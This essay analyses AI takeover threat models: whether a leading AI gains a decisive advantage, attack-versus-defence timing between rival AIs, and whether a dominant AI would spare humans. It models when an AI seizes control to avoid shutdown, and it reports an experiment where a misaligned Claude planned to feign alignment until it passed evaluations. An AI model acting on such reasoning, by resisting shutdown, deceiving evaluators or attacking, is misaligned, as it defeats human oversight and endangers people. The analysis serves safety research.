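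Governments can also be slow to act on what they discover. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post about national AI projects, imagines a state that is caught close to a decisive advantage and buys time with token concessions. The post mentions that two years passed between a defector's exposure of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme and the first foreign inspections. During a fast take-off, a delay of a few months could be enough for the state to gain its advantage. But its rivals might attack first, which is one way that an expected shift in power can cause a war.

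### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) assumed for the sake of argument that Christiano was right and that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world.

He drew his evidence from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough to conquer the world in the industrial era, a lead of four months to three years should be enough when everything moves 10 to 100 times faster. Technology companies often have leads of that size.

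Kokotajlo argued that one project could stay ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, contrary to a common objection. In his simple model, every project can use all public innovations plus its own private ones. The project with the most private innovations is therefore ahead of each rival, even if the rivals together discover far more, and it only has to keep its secrets well. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because the people and institutions involved would still be human. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, the Soviet Union took four more years to build its own.

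One of his figures is too high. He supposed that leaks might cut the leader's advantage to six months and compared this to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, six months would be equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times faster for six months to match the 30-year lead that he took as sufficient.

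Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. For example, a project with 90 private ideas is three years ahead of a rival that gains 30 ideas a year. If faster progress lets the rival gain 300 a year, the same 90 ideas give a lead of less than four months.

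He compared two projects that share nothing to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research that everyone can use, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The leader's advantage in ideas still grows slightly, but its advantage in time shrinks a lot.

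The correction matters because the original argument assumed that a shorter lead would be enough in a faster world. In the example, a 30-year lead at the old speed and a three-year lead at ten times that speed both amount to 900 ideas. A project with 90 private ideas has a tenth of what it needs at either speed. Faster progress brings it no closer to dominance unless its private stock also grows about tenfold, which can't happen if most new ideas are public. When a commenter suggested that a decisive advantage might depend on the lead in ideas, Kokotajlo replied that this could be right and that his own model was "a bit janky".

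Kokotajlo came to think that his corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion, at least for a take-off in which many projects contribute to progress. Grace had made the related point that before Bostrom's crossover, while most of an AI's improvement still comes from the outside world, the outside world is probably improving about as fast as the AI.

This supports the claim that a soft take-off produces near-equals, but only while research is shared. Kokotajlo thought a single corporation would probably still gain a decisive advantage if it were doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a take-off lasting several years. In his original scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early on, using public discoveries but no longer publishing their own. If they all did so, there would be fewer public discoveries for any of them to use.

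Kokotajlo and Christiano also turned out to disagree less than Kokotajlo had thought. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up, but he doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo, however, was imagining a company that gained control of the American government through AI-enhanced lobbying and activism rather than war, probably after its own AIs had taken over the company.

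### How close the leaders are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI systems into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By early summer 2026, the lead had changed 17 more times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

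A developer can stay ahead for longer than any of its models. OpenAI kept the top place in Epoch AI's scores when its GPT-5.5 Pro replaced its GPT-5.4 Pro after seven weeks. By June 2026, though, the leading companies were close as well. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with margins of error spanning more than ten points each. The best Google model that Epoch had scored was at 155.1.

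Followers outside these companies trailed by months. Epoch AI compared the best closed models with the best open-weight ones, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run. Between January and late May 2026, the open models were four months behind on average, counting an open model as caught up once it was no longer significantly worse than an earlier leader. If it has to score strictly higher, the average lag is six months. In an earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, the lag was three months, so the gap does not seem to be closing. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

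If capability doubled every four months, the open models' four-month lag would make the leader twice as capable as they are, and the Chinese models' seven-month lag would make it about 3.4 times as capable. If capability doubled every week, even a seven-week lag would make the leader 128 times as capable. A hard take-off could therefore leave the leader far ahead even though the race is close today. The index does not give these ratios directly, because its points measure expected test performance rather than multiples of ability or power. It also does not measure how many copies of a model its owner can afford to run.

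### Research that feeds itself

Whether such short doubling times are likely depends on how much AI systems speed up the research that improves them, and on how much harder further improvements may be to find. Suppose each doubling of capability makes research twice as fast, and the first doubling takes four months. If each further doubling requires one and a half times as much work as the one before, the next takes three months and the one after that just over two, and the whole series would finish within 16 months if nothing else slowed it. If each doubling requires two and a half times as much work, the next ones take five months and then more than six. AI still speeds up research in this second case, but progress slows without additional people or chips.

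In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback from AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. This suggests that the leading projects are still in the first phase of Bostrom's example, when most progress comes from people and purchased computing power, and rivals can hire and buy the same. The judgement applies only to the present, and the phase could end before outsiders notice.

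Public scores might not show a change like this, because a company can use a model in its own research long before releasing it. If one company keeps each new model to itself for six months while its rival releases models immediately, equal public scores mean the first company is six months ahead. Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the lead of closed models because the leading companies sometimes hold back their best systems for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its data include an unreleased Google system for mathematics that has no score. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests.

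There have been secret leads of several years in cryptography, a field close to software. Academic researchers discovered two of its central modern methods in 1976 and 1978. It emerged later that British government cryptographers had known both since the early 1970s.

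## Whether the leading AI can attack before its rivals can defend

A head start lets an AI defeat its rivals only if it can attack before they can defend themselves. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this race in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft that seems never to have been published in a journal. Cameron Kirk-Giannini's profile on the Center for AI Safety's website lists a journal for another of his papers but not for this one, and Goldstein's list of work on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, doesn't include the draft.

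### The lag-attack-defence model

The simplest version has two AIs, a leader and a follower. The leader attacks and the follower defends, each as soon as it can. Both first go through a take-off, which in the draft ends once an AI acts on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. The lag is the time between the start of the leader's take-off and the start of the follower's. An attack permanently disempowers a rival unless the rival has finished its defence, in which case the attack always fails.

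The leader can strike once its take-off time and attack time have passed. The follower is safe once the lag, its own take-off time and its defence time have passed. The leader therefore wins if

take-off time + attack time < lag + take-off time + defence time.

The model gives both AIs the same take-off time, so it cancels, which leaves

attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose an attack takes 20 days, a defence takes 10 and the lag is 15. The leader strikes 20 days after its take-off ends, but the follower's defence would not be ready until day 25. The follower loses even though it can defend twice as fast as the leader can attack. To win, the leader needs a lag longer than the attack time minus the defence time, which is 10 days here. If attack is quicker than defence, any lag is enough.

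Three different durations can be ranked in six ways. The last column of the table gives the draft's example probabilities for someone who expects a lag of months, an attack time of days and a defence time about half as long.

| Longest | Middle | Shortest | Result | Example probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | Attack | Defence | Leader wins | 0.70 |
| Lag | Defence | Attack | Leader wins | 0.20 |
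| Defence | Attack | Lag | Leader wins | 0.01 |
| Defence | Lag | Attack | Leader wins | 0.01 |
| Attack | Lag | Defence | Open | 0.04 |
| Attack | Defence | Lag | Open | 0.04 |

If the lag is longer than the attack time, the leader strikes before the follower has finished its take-off. If the defence time is longer than the attack time, the follower would be too slow even if it had started at the same moment. At least one of these conditions holds in each of the first four rows, so the outcome there is always unipolar. In the last two rows, attack takes longest, and the leader wins if the lag and the defence time add up to more than the attack time. With an attack time of 10 and a defence time of 5, the leader wins if the lag is 6 but not if it is 4.

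The first four probabilities add up to 0.92, which is a lower bound on the chance of a unipolar outcome because the other 0.08 could go either way. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer these numbers as an illustration. A lag of months is realistic for today's open-weight models, though the leading companies are closer together. The result depends mostly on the assumption that one AI could permanently disable another within days.

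The draft also shows how to calculate a single probability instead of a lower bound, by treating the three times as normally distributed. In one case, the lag averages 15, the attack time 30 and the defence time 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The leader wins only if the attack time is shorter than the lag and defence time combined, but on average it is 12 longer. If the three times vary independently, the standard deviation of this difference is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4. The leader therefore needs a difference about 2.75 standard deviations better than average, which has a probability of about 0.003. In the draft's other case, where the lag averages 60, the attack time 6 and the defence time 3, the leader is almost certain to win.

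In the first case, the leader's chance depends heavily on the average lag. Raising that average from 15 to 20 increases the chance to 5%, and it reaches 50% at 27 and 97% at 35. The result also depends on how precisely the lag and the attack time can be known. With the original averages but standard deviations of 6 for the lag and 10 for the attack time, the leader's chance is about 15%, roughly fifty times what it was in the first case.

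### Whether the leader would choose to attack

In a later version of the model, the leader decides whether to attack. It makes the same break-even calculation as before, but its chance of success now includes the chance that the follower never builds a defence. At a 92% chance of success, the leader holds back only if it would lose more than 11.5 times as much from failure as it would gain from victory. At 0.3%, it attacks only if it would gain more than about 330 times as much from victory as it would lose from failure.

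Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be worth much more to the leader than peace. They expect peace to be worth somewhat more than a failed attack, because a failed attacker may lose its trading partners or suffer retaliation. If failure were no worse than peace, the leader would attack whenever it had any chance of success. They conclude that leaders will almost always attack, and followers almost always defend, unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

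The conclusion about followers assumes that a defence requires almost no resources. If defences required a lot, a follower that thought it was too far behind might spend its resources on something else, and the leader would be more likely to succeed.

In the next version, either AI can attack or defend. An attack by the follower succeeds only if the lag plus the attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time. If the attack takes 20 days and the lag is 15, the leader's defence would have to take more than 35 days for the attack to succeed. A follower that prepares an attack instead of a defence also risks being destroyed before it can launch the attack, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it will rarely try.

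They think the leader, by contrast, will usually prefer attack to defence. A failed attack would leave it facing a hostile rival, but so would a successful defence. This reasoning depends on the model having only one round. In a second round, the surviving rival could strike back at a leader that had spent its time on an attack and had no finished defence. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, a forum post about whether the first powerful AI would have to strike pre-emptively, concludes instead that when defence is easier than attack, building defences makes at least as much sense as attacking first.

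One of the draft's proposals is to give AIs less information about their opponents' capabilities, so that a leader that would otherwise be sure of winning is less likely to attack. But this could also encourage an attack by a leader that would otherwise be sure of losing. In the case with a probability of 0.003, a leader that knew the times precisely would almost certainly see that an attack was hopeless. With the wider spread, it would put its chances at 15%, which might be enough to tempt it.

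### Not knowing who leads, and facing many rivals

An AI may not know whether it is ahead. Suppose an attack takes eight months, a defence takes five, and the follower is six months behind the leader. An AI that is certain it leads expects to win, because its rival's defence won't be ready for eleven months. An AI that knows the size of the lag but thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the follower has at best an even chance of winning. If it is behind, its rival may destroy it while it is still preparing.

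Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that this uncertainty pushes an AI towards defence, since being attacked without a defence is the worst outcome. They are right that an attack is worth less to an AI that may be behind. But with these times, a defence would not save the follower from an attacking leader either, because the attack would come in month 8 and the defence would not be ready until month 11. Defence protects an AI that is behind only if attacks take longer than 11 months. Doubt about who leads therefore favours defence most when there is also a fair chance that attacks are slow.

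More rivals make a complete victory harder. The attacker must defeat each rival in less time than that rival's lag plus its defence time, and dividing its resources among the attacks makes each one slower. If it had a 92% chance against each rival and the results were independent, its chance of defeating all of them would be 66% with five rivals and 43% with ten. Each AI also faces more potential attackers, which gives it another reason to build a defence.

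The results would not be independent if the rivals shared a weakness. Ten AIs that run on the same software might all fall to one attack, which is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a more varied population to be harder to conquer. Adding a rival far behind the leader also matters less than adding one close to the front, because the distant rival is easier to beat. The draft mentions that disabling a few key opponents could be worth a great deal to the attacker even if others survived.

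Adding rival AIs can make a successful takeover less likely but an attempted one more likely, because each additional AI might attack. If each of ten AIs had an independent 5% chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack would be about 40%. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) warns that a single AI with an incentive to seize power could destabilise a world with several AIs, and that one of two hostile AIs might move against humans first to gain an advantage over the other.

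### Why the speed of take-off drops out

Since take-off time cancels, in the simple model the length of take-off does not affect whether the outcome is unipolar. Its shape does not affect this either. This contradicts Bostrom's view that a slow start and a fast finish widen the gap. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein trace the disagreement to their assumption that outcomes are certain. In their model, a finished defence always holds, no matter how much more capable the attacker is.

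They suggest replacing this rule with a contest success function, a formula that converts opponents' relative strength into their chances of winning. In the simplest version, a side's chance equals its share of the total strength. In the earlier example of accelerating growth, a leader that stayed six months ahead of its follower was 1.3 times as capable at the crossover and about 260 times as capable later on. The formula gives the leader a 57% chance of winning at the crossover and a 99.6% chance later. Because the lag is the same in both cases, the difference in odds here comes almost entirely from the shape of take-off.

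Even when outcomes are certain, the speed of take-off can matter by changing how long attack and defence take. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who judge multipolar outcomes to be safer for humans, consider limiting the resources available to AIs. They start with an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51, so the leader narrowly wins, because lag and defence add up to 101. If scarcity makes attack and defence each take 50% longer, the attack takes 150, but lag and defence add up to only 126, so the attack comes too late.

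A take-off that ends with much faster AIs can turn a harmless lag into a decisive one, unless the lag shrinks too. If AIs could do everything ten times faster, an attack would take 15 and a defence 7.5, so a lag of 51 would be far more than the leader needed. Resource limits slow both attack and defence, which helps the rivals only if attack takes longer than defence. If defence takes longer, the leader stays ahead.

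The follower's developers could also begin its defence before its take-off is over. The draft proposes that they find and repair weaknesses in advance, perhaps with automated tools, which would shorten the defence time. A soft take-off gives them longer to do this. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a collection of arguments from the think tank IAPS, likewise expects that a take-off lasting months to years would give China time to notice an American lead and respond. It says a sudden algorithmic breakthrough could surprise China, but considers this unlikely because progress has been so steady.

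Finally, take-off time cancels out only if it is the same for both AIs. If the follower's take-off lasts 10% longer than the leader's, perhaps because its developers spend more effort on making it safe, the follower falls a further three days behind when the leader's take-off lasts one month, and a further six months behind when it lasts five years. A follower that learns from the leader might instead be 10% faster and gain the same amount of time, so a long take-off could help either side.

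### Whether attack is quicker than defence

The most important question in the model is whether defence takes longer than attack. If it does, even a tiny lag is enough for the leader to attack before a follower can defend. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that it does, based on cybersecurity research. Suppose a leader and a follower each have the resources to find one flaw in the follower's systems. The follower is safe only if both find the same flaw, which is unlikely. With more resources, the advantage may shift to the follower, because it could find and repair nearly every flaw, leaving the leader little to exploit.

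To see how this shift would work, suppose a system has 100 flaws, each side finds the same share of them at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can still use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |
| 100% | 0 |

Better tools for finding flaws would at first help the attacker and then, beyond the halfway point, the defender. A very capable AI might be able to make its own systems almost flawless. But a follower that had only just finished its take-off might still be near that halfway point, where the attacker's advantage is greatest, and a single usable flaw might be enough to let an attacker in.

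This argument is about how easy attack and defence are, but the model depends on how long they take. An attacker may find a flaw in an hour and still need weeks to reach the systems that matter. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) counts the time an attack takes as one of the defender's advantages. Defenders can also design and watch their own networks, and an attacker has to get through every layer of protection. The paper lists 44 ways AI could affect cyber conflict, and predicts that AI will improve some aspects, hinder others and leave some unchanged. These mixed predictions are a weak basis for assuming that defence will be slower.

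An attack that permanently disempowers a rival would probably have to reach beyond the rival's networks, and the slowest part of the attack would then determine how long it takes. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, points out in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that an AI has no reliable way around an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. The AI could try to cross the gap using people or tampered hardware, but this would take longer than a remote attack. Perry World House also expects land warfare to remain slow against a well-prepared defence, because dispersed and hidden forces can give up territory to gain time.

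An AI faces a similar difficulty if its rival is backed by a state with nuclear weapons. IAPS argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a nuclear arsenal before the other side noticed and intervened. The systems that command the weapons can be air-gapped, and physically disabling all of them would require more speculative methods, such as miniature attack drones. If these obstacles are real, attack is likely to be the longest of the three times, and the outcome falls in one of the two open rows of the first table.

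### More than one round

In the model, the first clash decides the outcome. Wu doubts there is always a point at which a leader becomes dominant, and adds that a leader may have to keep its lead for some time before the lead has any effect. A rival that survives an attack can also punish the attacker, as in the repeated games described earlier.

Repeated encounters do not guarantee restraint. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language models chose in each round between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as one attacked. When the models did not know when the game would end, 65% of games ended in conflict. Some models argued for striking first as a precaution, while others tried to keep the peace because the game might continue. When the games had a fixed end, all of them ended in conflict, after an average of 1.7 peaceful rounds. Allowing the models to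 communicate reduced the conflict rate to 42.5%. The models could not build defences, so the experiment does not test the race between attack and defence, but it suggests that one-shot game models miss the effect of even simple communication.

The draft also assumes that the AIs cannot avoid conflict by bargaining, an option central to Goldstein's later paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. And it assumes that neither AI can see what the other has decided. If the follower could see the leader preparing to attack, it would know to defend itself, and the leader could no longer count on finding it unprotected.

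A leader might also come to dominate without attacking anyone, and then even a perfect defence would not protect its rivals. The research organisation RAND describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which better AI leads to wider use, and the leader reinvests the proceeds in still better AI until its rivals can no longer catch up.

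## Whether a single dominant superintelligence has reason to cooperate

An AI that has come to dominate, by attacking its rivals or by outgrowing them, can be nearly certain of winning any further fight. It might still leave the remaining humans and weaker AIs alone because it profits from trading with them, fears the damage they could do in a fight, suspects that someone stronger is watching, or cares about them a little.

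### Trade and theft

The argument from trade rests on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, tests its relevance to AI in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*. In his example, a human needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while the AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video.

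To make a video, the human gives up one hamburger and the AI gives up four. Both gain if they exchange a video for anything between one and four hamburgers. If they trade one video for two hamburgers, the human uses 10,000 joules to make the video and receives hamburgers that would have taken 20,000 joules to make. The AI saves 10 joules, because making two hamburgers takes it 10 joules and making a video would have taken 20.

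But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules that the human spent on one. It would gain a thousand times more by taking the human's energy than by trading. Armstrong concludes that comparative advantage will make an AI trade with people who already have some protection against theft, but does not give people that protection.

The economic principle is still correct, but it compares trading with a partner to leaving the partner alone, so it assumes that both parties keep what they own. It doesn't cover a party that can rob its partner or replace the partner with a machine that runs on the same energy. Armstrong gives several reasons why strong nations trade with weak ones, none of which has to apply to a superintelligence. Few nations are better at everything, much of a country's value lies in people and infrastructure that an invader would struggle to use, and governments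 dislike risk and have to persuade their own public.

Trade gives the human little protection. Peace is worth 10 joules per trade to the AI, and victory is worth 10,000. If the AI loses only that trade when a theft fails, it should attack whenever its chance of success is better than one in 1,000. Armstrong gives a figure of one in 50,000 for an AI whose whole future lasts a single day, in which the human can make 100 videos. The stolen energy would yield 50,000 videos, so his figure fits an AI that loses the equivalent of one video by failing. If it loses all 100 trades, the break-even chance is again one in 1,000. An AI ten times as efficient would save only 1 joule per trade, and its break-even chance would fall to one in 10,000.

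The AI's possible losses matter far more than the trade. Suppose it has 1,000,000 joules of its own and would lose everything if the theft failed. Peace is then worth 1,000,010 joules and victory 1,010,000, so the AI needs a 99% chance of success for theft to be worthwhile. Almost all of this restraint comes from the danger to the AI's own property, and by definition nobody can put a dominant AI in that danger.

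Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib are more hopeful about trade. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), they expect human labour to keep some value long after AIs surpass humans at every task, because an AI's time may become too valuable to spend on lesser work. This can happen while there are too few AIs to do all the work worth doing. However, humans need land, food and a narrow range of temperatures. Once the AI can build a simple machine that does more with the same land and energy, it gains by replacing humans.

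### Trading with ants

People often illustrate the weakness of trade with the fact that humans don't trade with ants, but Katja Grace argued that this is mainly because humans and ants can't communicate. She listed 19 valuable services, including surveillance, that ants could provide if humans could explain what they wanted. Many people would happily give ants sugar to stay out of the kitchen. Humans and AIs can talk to each other, so on her view the ant example gives little reason to expect an AI to refuse to trade.

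Several readers replied that ants lack understanding as well as language. An ant colony couldn't grasp what a spy should look for, and if it agreed to leave a house, it would probably be back within a week. Humans might likewise fail to understand what a superintelligence wanted from them. Another reader argued that a worker with even a 1% chance of sabotaging the job may not be worth hiring.

Domestic animals are a harder case for Grace's argument. Humans communicate well enough with dogs to get useful work from them, but they get it through ownership and breeding, and the owner decides what the dog receives in return. Beekeepers take a hive's honey and leave cheap syrup in its place. A superintelligence that wanted something from humans could get it the same way.

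A defender of trade offered mosquitoes as a counterexample. If mosquitoes could keep an agreement, humans might need fewer resources to supply them with stored blood than to exterminate them, however great the difference in power. On this view, the choice depends on which option takes fewer resources. But the supply must continue every year, while extermination happens once, so a more patient agent again has more reason to attack. An agent that gives each year 99% of the weight of the year before would choose extermination if it took less than 100 times the resources of one year's supply. At 99.9%, the limit rises to 1,000 times.

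### Fear of resistance

An AI has more to lose from conflict if it expects humans to fight back. Salib and Goldstein model humanity and an AI as two players that can each attack or ignore the other. Each gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack, because each gets more by attacking whether or not the other does.

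The payoffs reflect current law. An AI company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at will, with the state's help. An AI with goals of its own therefore already expects the worst, and threatening further punishment would no more deter it than threatening prison would deter someone facing execution. Humans can still shift the break-even point by making peace better for the AI.

Salib and Goldstein first consider a right not to be deleted. In their example, this right raises the payoff to an AI that obeys while humans exploit it from 0 to 1,500. War would give it only 1,000, so it obeys. But if humans stopped exploiting it, the AI would get 3,000 by leaving them alone and 5,000 by attacking, so humans would have to keep mistreating it to stay safe. The result is also fragile, because the AI would go to war if its payoff under exploitation were 900 instead of 1,500.

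They prefer to give AIs the rights corporations have to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then trade a vaccine for computing time and enforce the bargain in court. Each exchange earns each side 3, and the two sides can keep trading indefinitely, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it.

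The total of 1,667 exchanges ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but this is true only for very patient agents. As in the earlier repeated games, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the weight on the next exchange. This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.9997, trade overtakes attack after 2,311 exchanges. At 0.999, the whole series is worth 3,000, so trade never overtakes attack.

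Trade does not become the dominant strategy either, although the paper describes it that way. If one side attacks, the other still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, which makes the new game a Stag Hunt. If the series of exchanges is worth 6,000, each side should trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to trade. If the series is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%.

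Their model also leaves out anything the victor earns after the 5,000. A real victor would keep using what it had captured. If that earned it 3 per round without human help, attack would stay 5,000 ahead of trade forever. The proposal therefore works only if humans add more as partners than the AI could make from their land, energy and computers. Armstrong's hamburger example raises the same issue.

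Salib and Goldstein limit their claims to AIs of "moderate power", meaning a wide band around human ability. Humans can switch off a weaker system. A much stronger one could reliably overpower humanity, and may neither need anything from humans nor risk anything by attacking. In his paper on war between AI and humanity, Goldstein writes that strategic models of conflict no longer apply when the gap in power becomes extreme, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. Contract rights might keep the peace during a soft take-off while AIs pass through the middle band, but they would not restrain an AI that had risen above it, because the courts depend on human power, which such an AI exceeds.

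### When fear makes an AI attack

Humans who can resist an AI can also frighten it. Denis Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* describes an AI that earns 1 per step until humans shut it down, which they do with probability s at each step. Staying obedient is worth

1/(1 − δ(1 − s)).

Alternatively, the AI can pay a one-time cost K to take control. It earns nothing in that step, but from the next step on it earns 1 forever. This is worth

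δ/(1 − δ) − K.

Subtracting the first expression from δ/(1 − δ) gives the highest cost at which the AI would still attack:

| Weight on the next step (δ) | Risk of shutdown per step (s) | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 8.0 |
| 0.99 | 0 | Never attacks |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 50% | Never attacks |

A patient AI would give up nearly 49 steps of income to avoid a 1% risk. Saklakov infers that patient AIs will tend to attack unless their designers make them value human control for its own sake. But he assumes the attack always succeeds. If failure means shutdown and the attack costs 10, the patient AI in the first row needs a 61% chance of success for attacking to be worthwhile.

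In this model, the AI's only motive to attack is fear of being shut down, since victory does not raise its income. An AI that faces no risk of shutdown never attacks, because even a free attack would lose it one step's income and gain it nothing. A dominant AI faces almost no such risk, so it has little reason to attack out of fear. If taking human resources raised its income by even 10%, however, it would give up as much as 8.9 steps of income to get them, and because it is dominant, an attack would take very little of its income.

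Saklakov also argues that humans and the AI can live in peace only if an attack would leave the AI worse off. If it wouldn't, humans who understand this will shut the AI down first. He holds the risk of shutdown fixed even when humans choose to trust the AI, although he acknowledges that an expected attack would in effect raise that risk. If trust instead lowered the risk to zero, the AI in his model would prefer peace. Humans might therefore make themselves somewhat safer by giving up their power to shut the AI down, but they would then be relying on it having nothing to gain from their resources.

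### Doubts about being unobserved

An AI that seems to dominate the world might be wrong about its position. It may be in a convincing test environment built by its developers, or in a simulation run by someone more powerful. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that the mere possibility of a simulator could restrain an AI better than a physical barrier.

Suppose an AI is sure that an attack would succeed in the real world and fail in a test. If it assigns probability t to being in a test, its chance of success is 1 − t. In the earlier case where the break-even probability was 0.29, the AI holds back only if t is above 71%. If peace is worth 80% as much as victory and failure is worth nothing, it holds back if t is above 20%. With Yudkowsky's payoffs, where a 1% chance of success was enough to justify an attack, the AI would have to be 99% sure it was in a test to hold back.

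These figures assume that the AI has as much at stake in the test as in reality. An AI that wants real paperclips may not care what happens to simulated ones. Suppose peace is worth 10 in reality but only 0.1 in a simulation, while an attack is worth 30 in reality and nothing in a simulation. An AI that is 99% sure it lives in a simulation values peace at 0.199 and attack at 0.3. It should attack, because the larger stakes in reality outweigh the low probability that its situation is real.

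Simulators could avoid this problem by offering a reward in their own world to AIs that behave well. This works only if the AI believes that such simulators are likely and that they reward kindness to humans. Simulators might want something else, such as a ruthless AI, and some of these possibilities would cancel out. Defenders of the argument can answer that beings who evolved as humans did are more likely than most to simulate human history and to care how it ends. Neither side has a good way to estimate the probabilities.

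A more practical weakness of ordinary tests is that the AI can wait. Salib and Goldstein mention an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned version of Claude. In its reasoning, the model planned to "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed every evaluation. As long as its position stayed secure, a dominant AI could spend years looking for signs of a test and lose little by waiting. Humans would be safe only while it still suspected that it was being tested.

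A dominant AI might also expect to meet equals, such as AIs built by distant civilisations. If they learned that it had mistreated weaker beings, they might refuse to deal with it or treat it as a threat. But the AI controls the evidence about its own past, and these equals might not care what happened to humanity. Even if they did care, they might be satisfied with detailed records of human minds, which the AI could store without keeping any humans alive.

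Still, the argument needs only a small probability if sparing humans takes few of the AI's resources. An AI that gives up a billionth of its resources to spare them gains in expectation if it sees a 1% chance of meeting strangers who would reward it with more than a ten-millionth of its resources.

### Cheap kindness

The philosopher David Hume considered a similar imbalance of power in 1751, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagined rational creatures living among humans but so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel the effects of their resentment. Hume thought "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could own only what we allowed them to own. By the same reasoning, humans would have no property rights against a dominant AI once they lost the power to defend them. The AI could still treat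 humans gently, but Hume was relying on a human sentiment that an AI may not share.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano disagree about how likely an AI is to be completely indifferent to humans. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares asks why an AI "truly indifferent" to humans would destroy them when it has no grudge against them. He starts with Yudkowsky's remark that humans are made of atoms the AI could use for something else. His argument applies only to a completely indifferent AI, which Christiano thinks is unlikely.

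Christiano argues that a mind with many messy preferences, formed by a process nobody fully controls, will probably have at least one part in a trillion of kindness. Selection would be unlikely to remove so small a preference, because acting on it takes almost no resources. He finds it plausible that AIs will be at least somewhat nice to humans, as humans are to some animals.

Even a very small amount of kindness might be enough for an AI to spare humans. Suppose it does so if the weight it puts on their survival exceeds the share of its resources it would have to give up. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If the AI had to give up only that light, a weight of one billionth would be enough. A weight of one trillionth would be too little for an AI confined to the solar system, but enough for one with a thousand similar stars.

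The AI may have to give up much more than this to spare humans, because it would start on Earth. Avoiding harm to them could slow its first factories and power stations, and so delay its expansion into space. If the delay lost it a billionth of everything it could ever reach, a weight of a trillionth on human welfare would be a thousand times too small to justify the loss. Even if the AI spared humans in the long run, it might kill many of them early on, in a fight for control or through the side effects of rapid industrial growth.

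Soares expects kindness itself to be rarer than Christiano does. According to a reader's comment on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Yudkowsky holds a similar view, that human kindness depends on so many accidents of evolution that an alien species might have perhaps a 5% chance of developing it, and a mind produced by machine learning almost none. The reader notes that this assumes kindness is very unusual in minds, and Christiano has asked what makes it so unusual. Language models learn from human writing, which contains a great deal of kindness, and this gives his side some support. But human writing also contains cruelty and indifference, so imitation alone does not determine which of these traits would guide a powerful AI.

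An AI could also care about humans in a way that does them little good. Another commenter on the same essay distinguishes caring about how cows look from caring whether actual cows get what they want. An AI that cared about humans only in the first way might replace them with something it found more pleasing. Christiano accepts that an AI's concern for humans could conflict with what humans prefer. His disagreement with Soares is therefore mainly about whether people would survive, and he does not claim that they would keep control of their future. One participant worried that readers might see an even chance of surviving under a misaligned AI as a reason not to fear building one.

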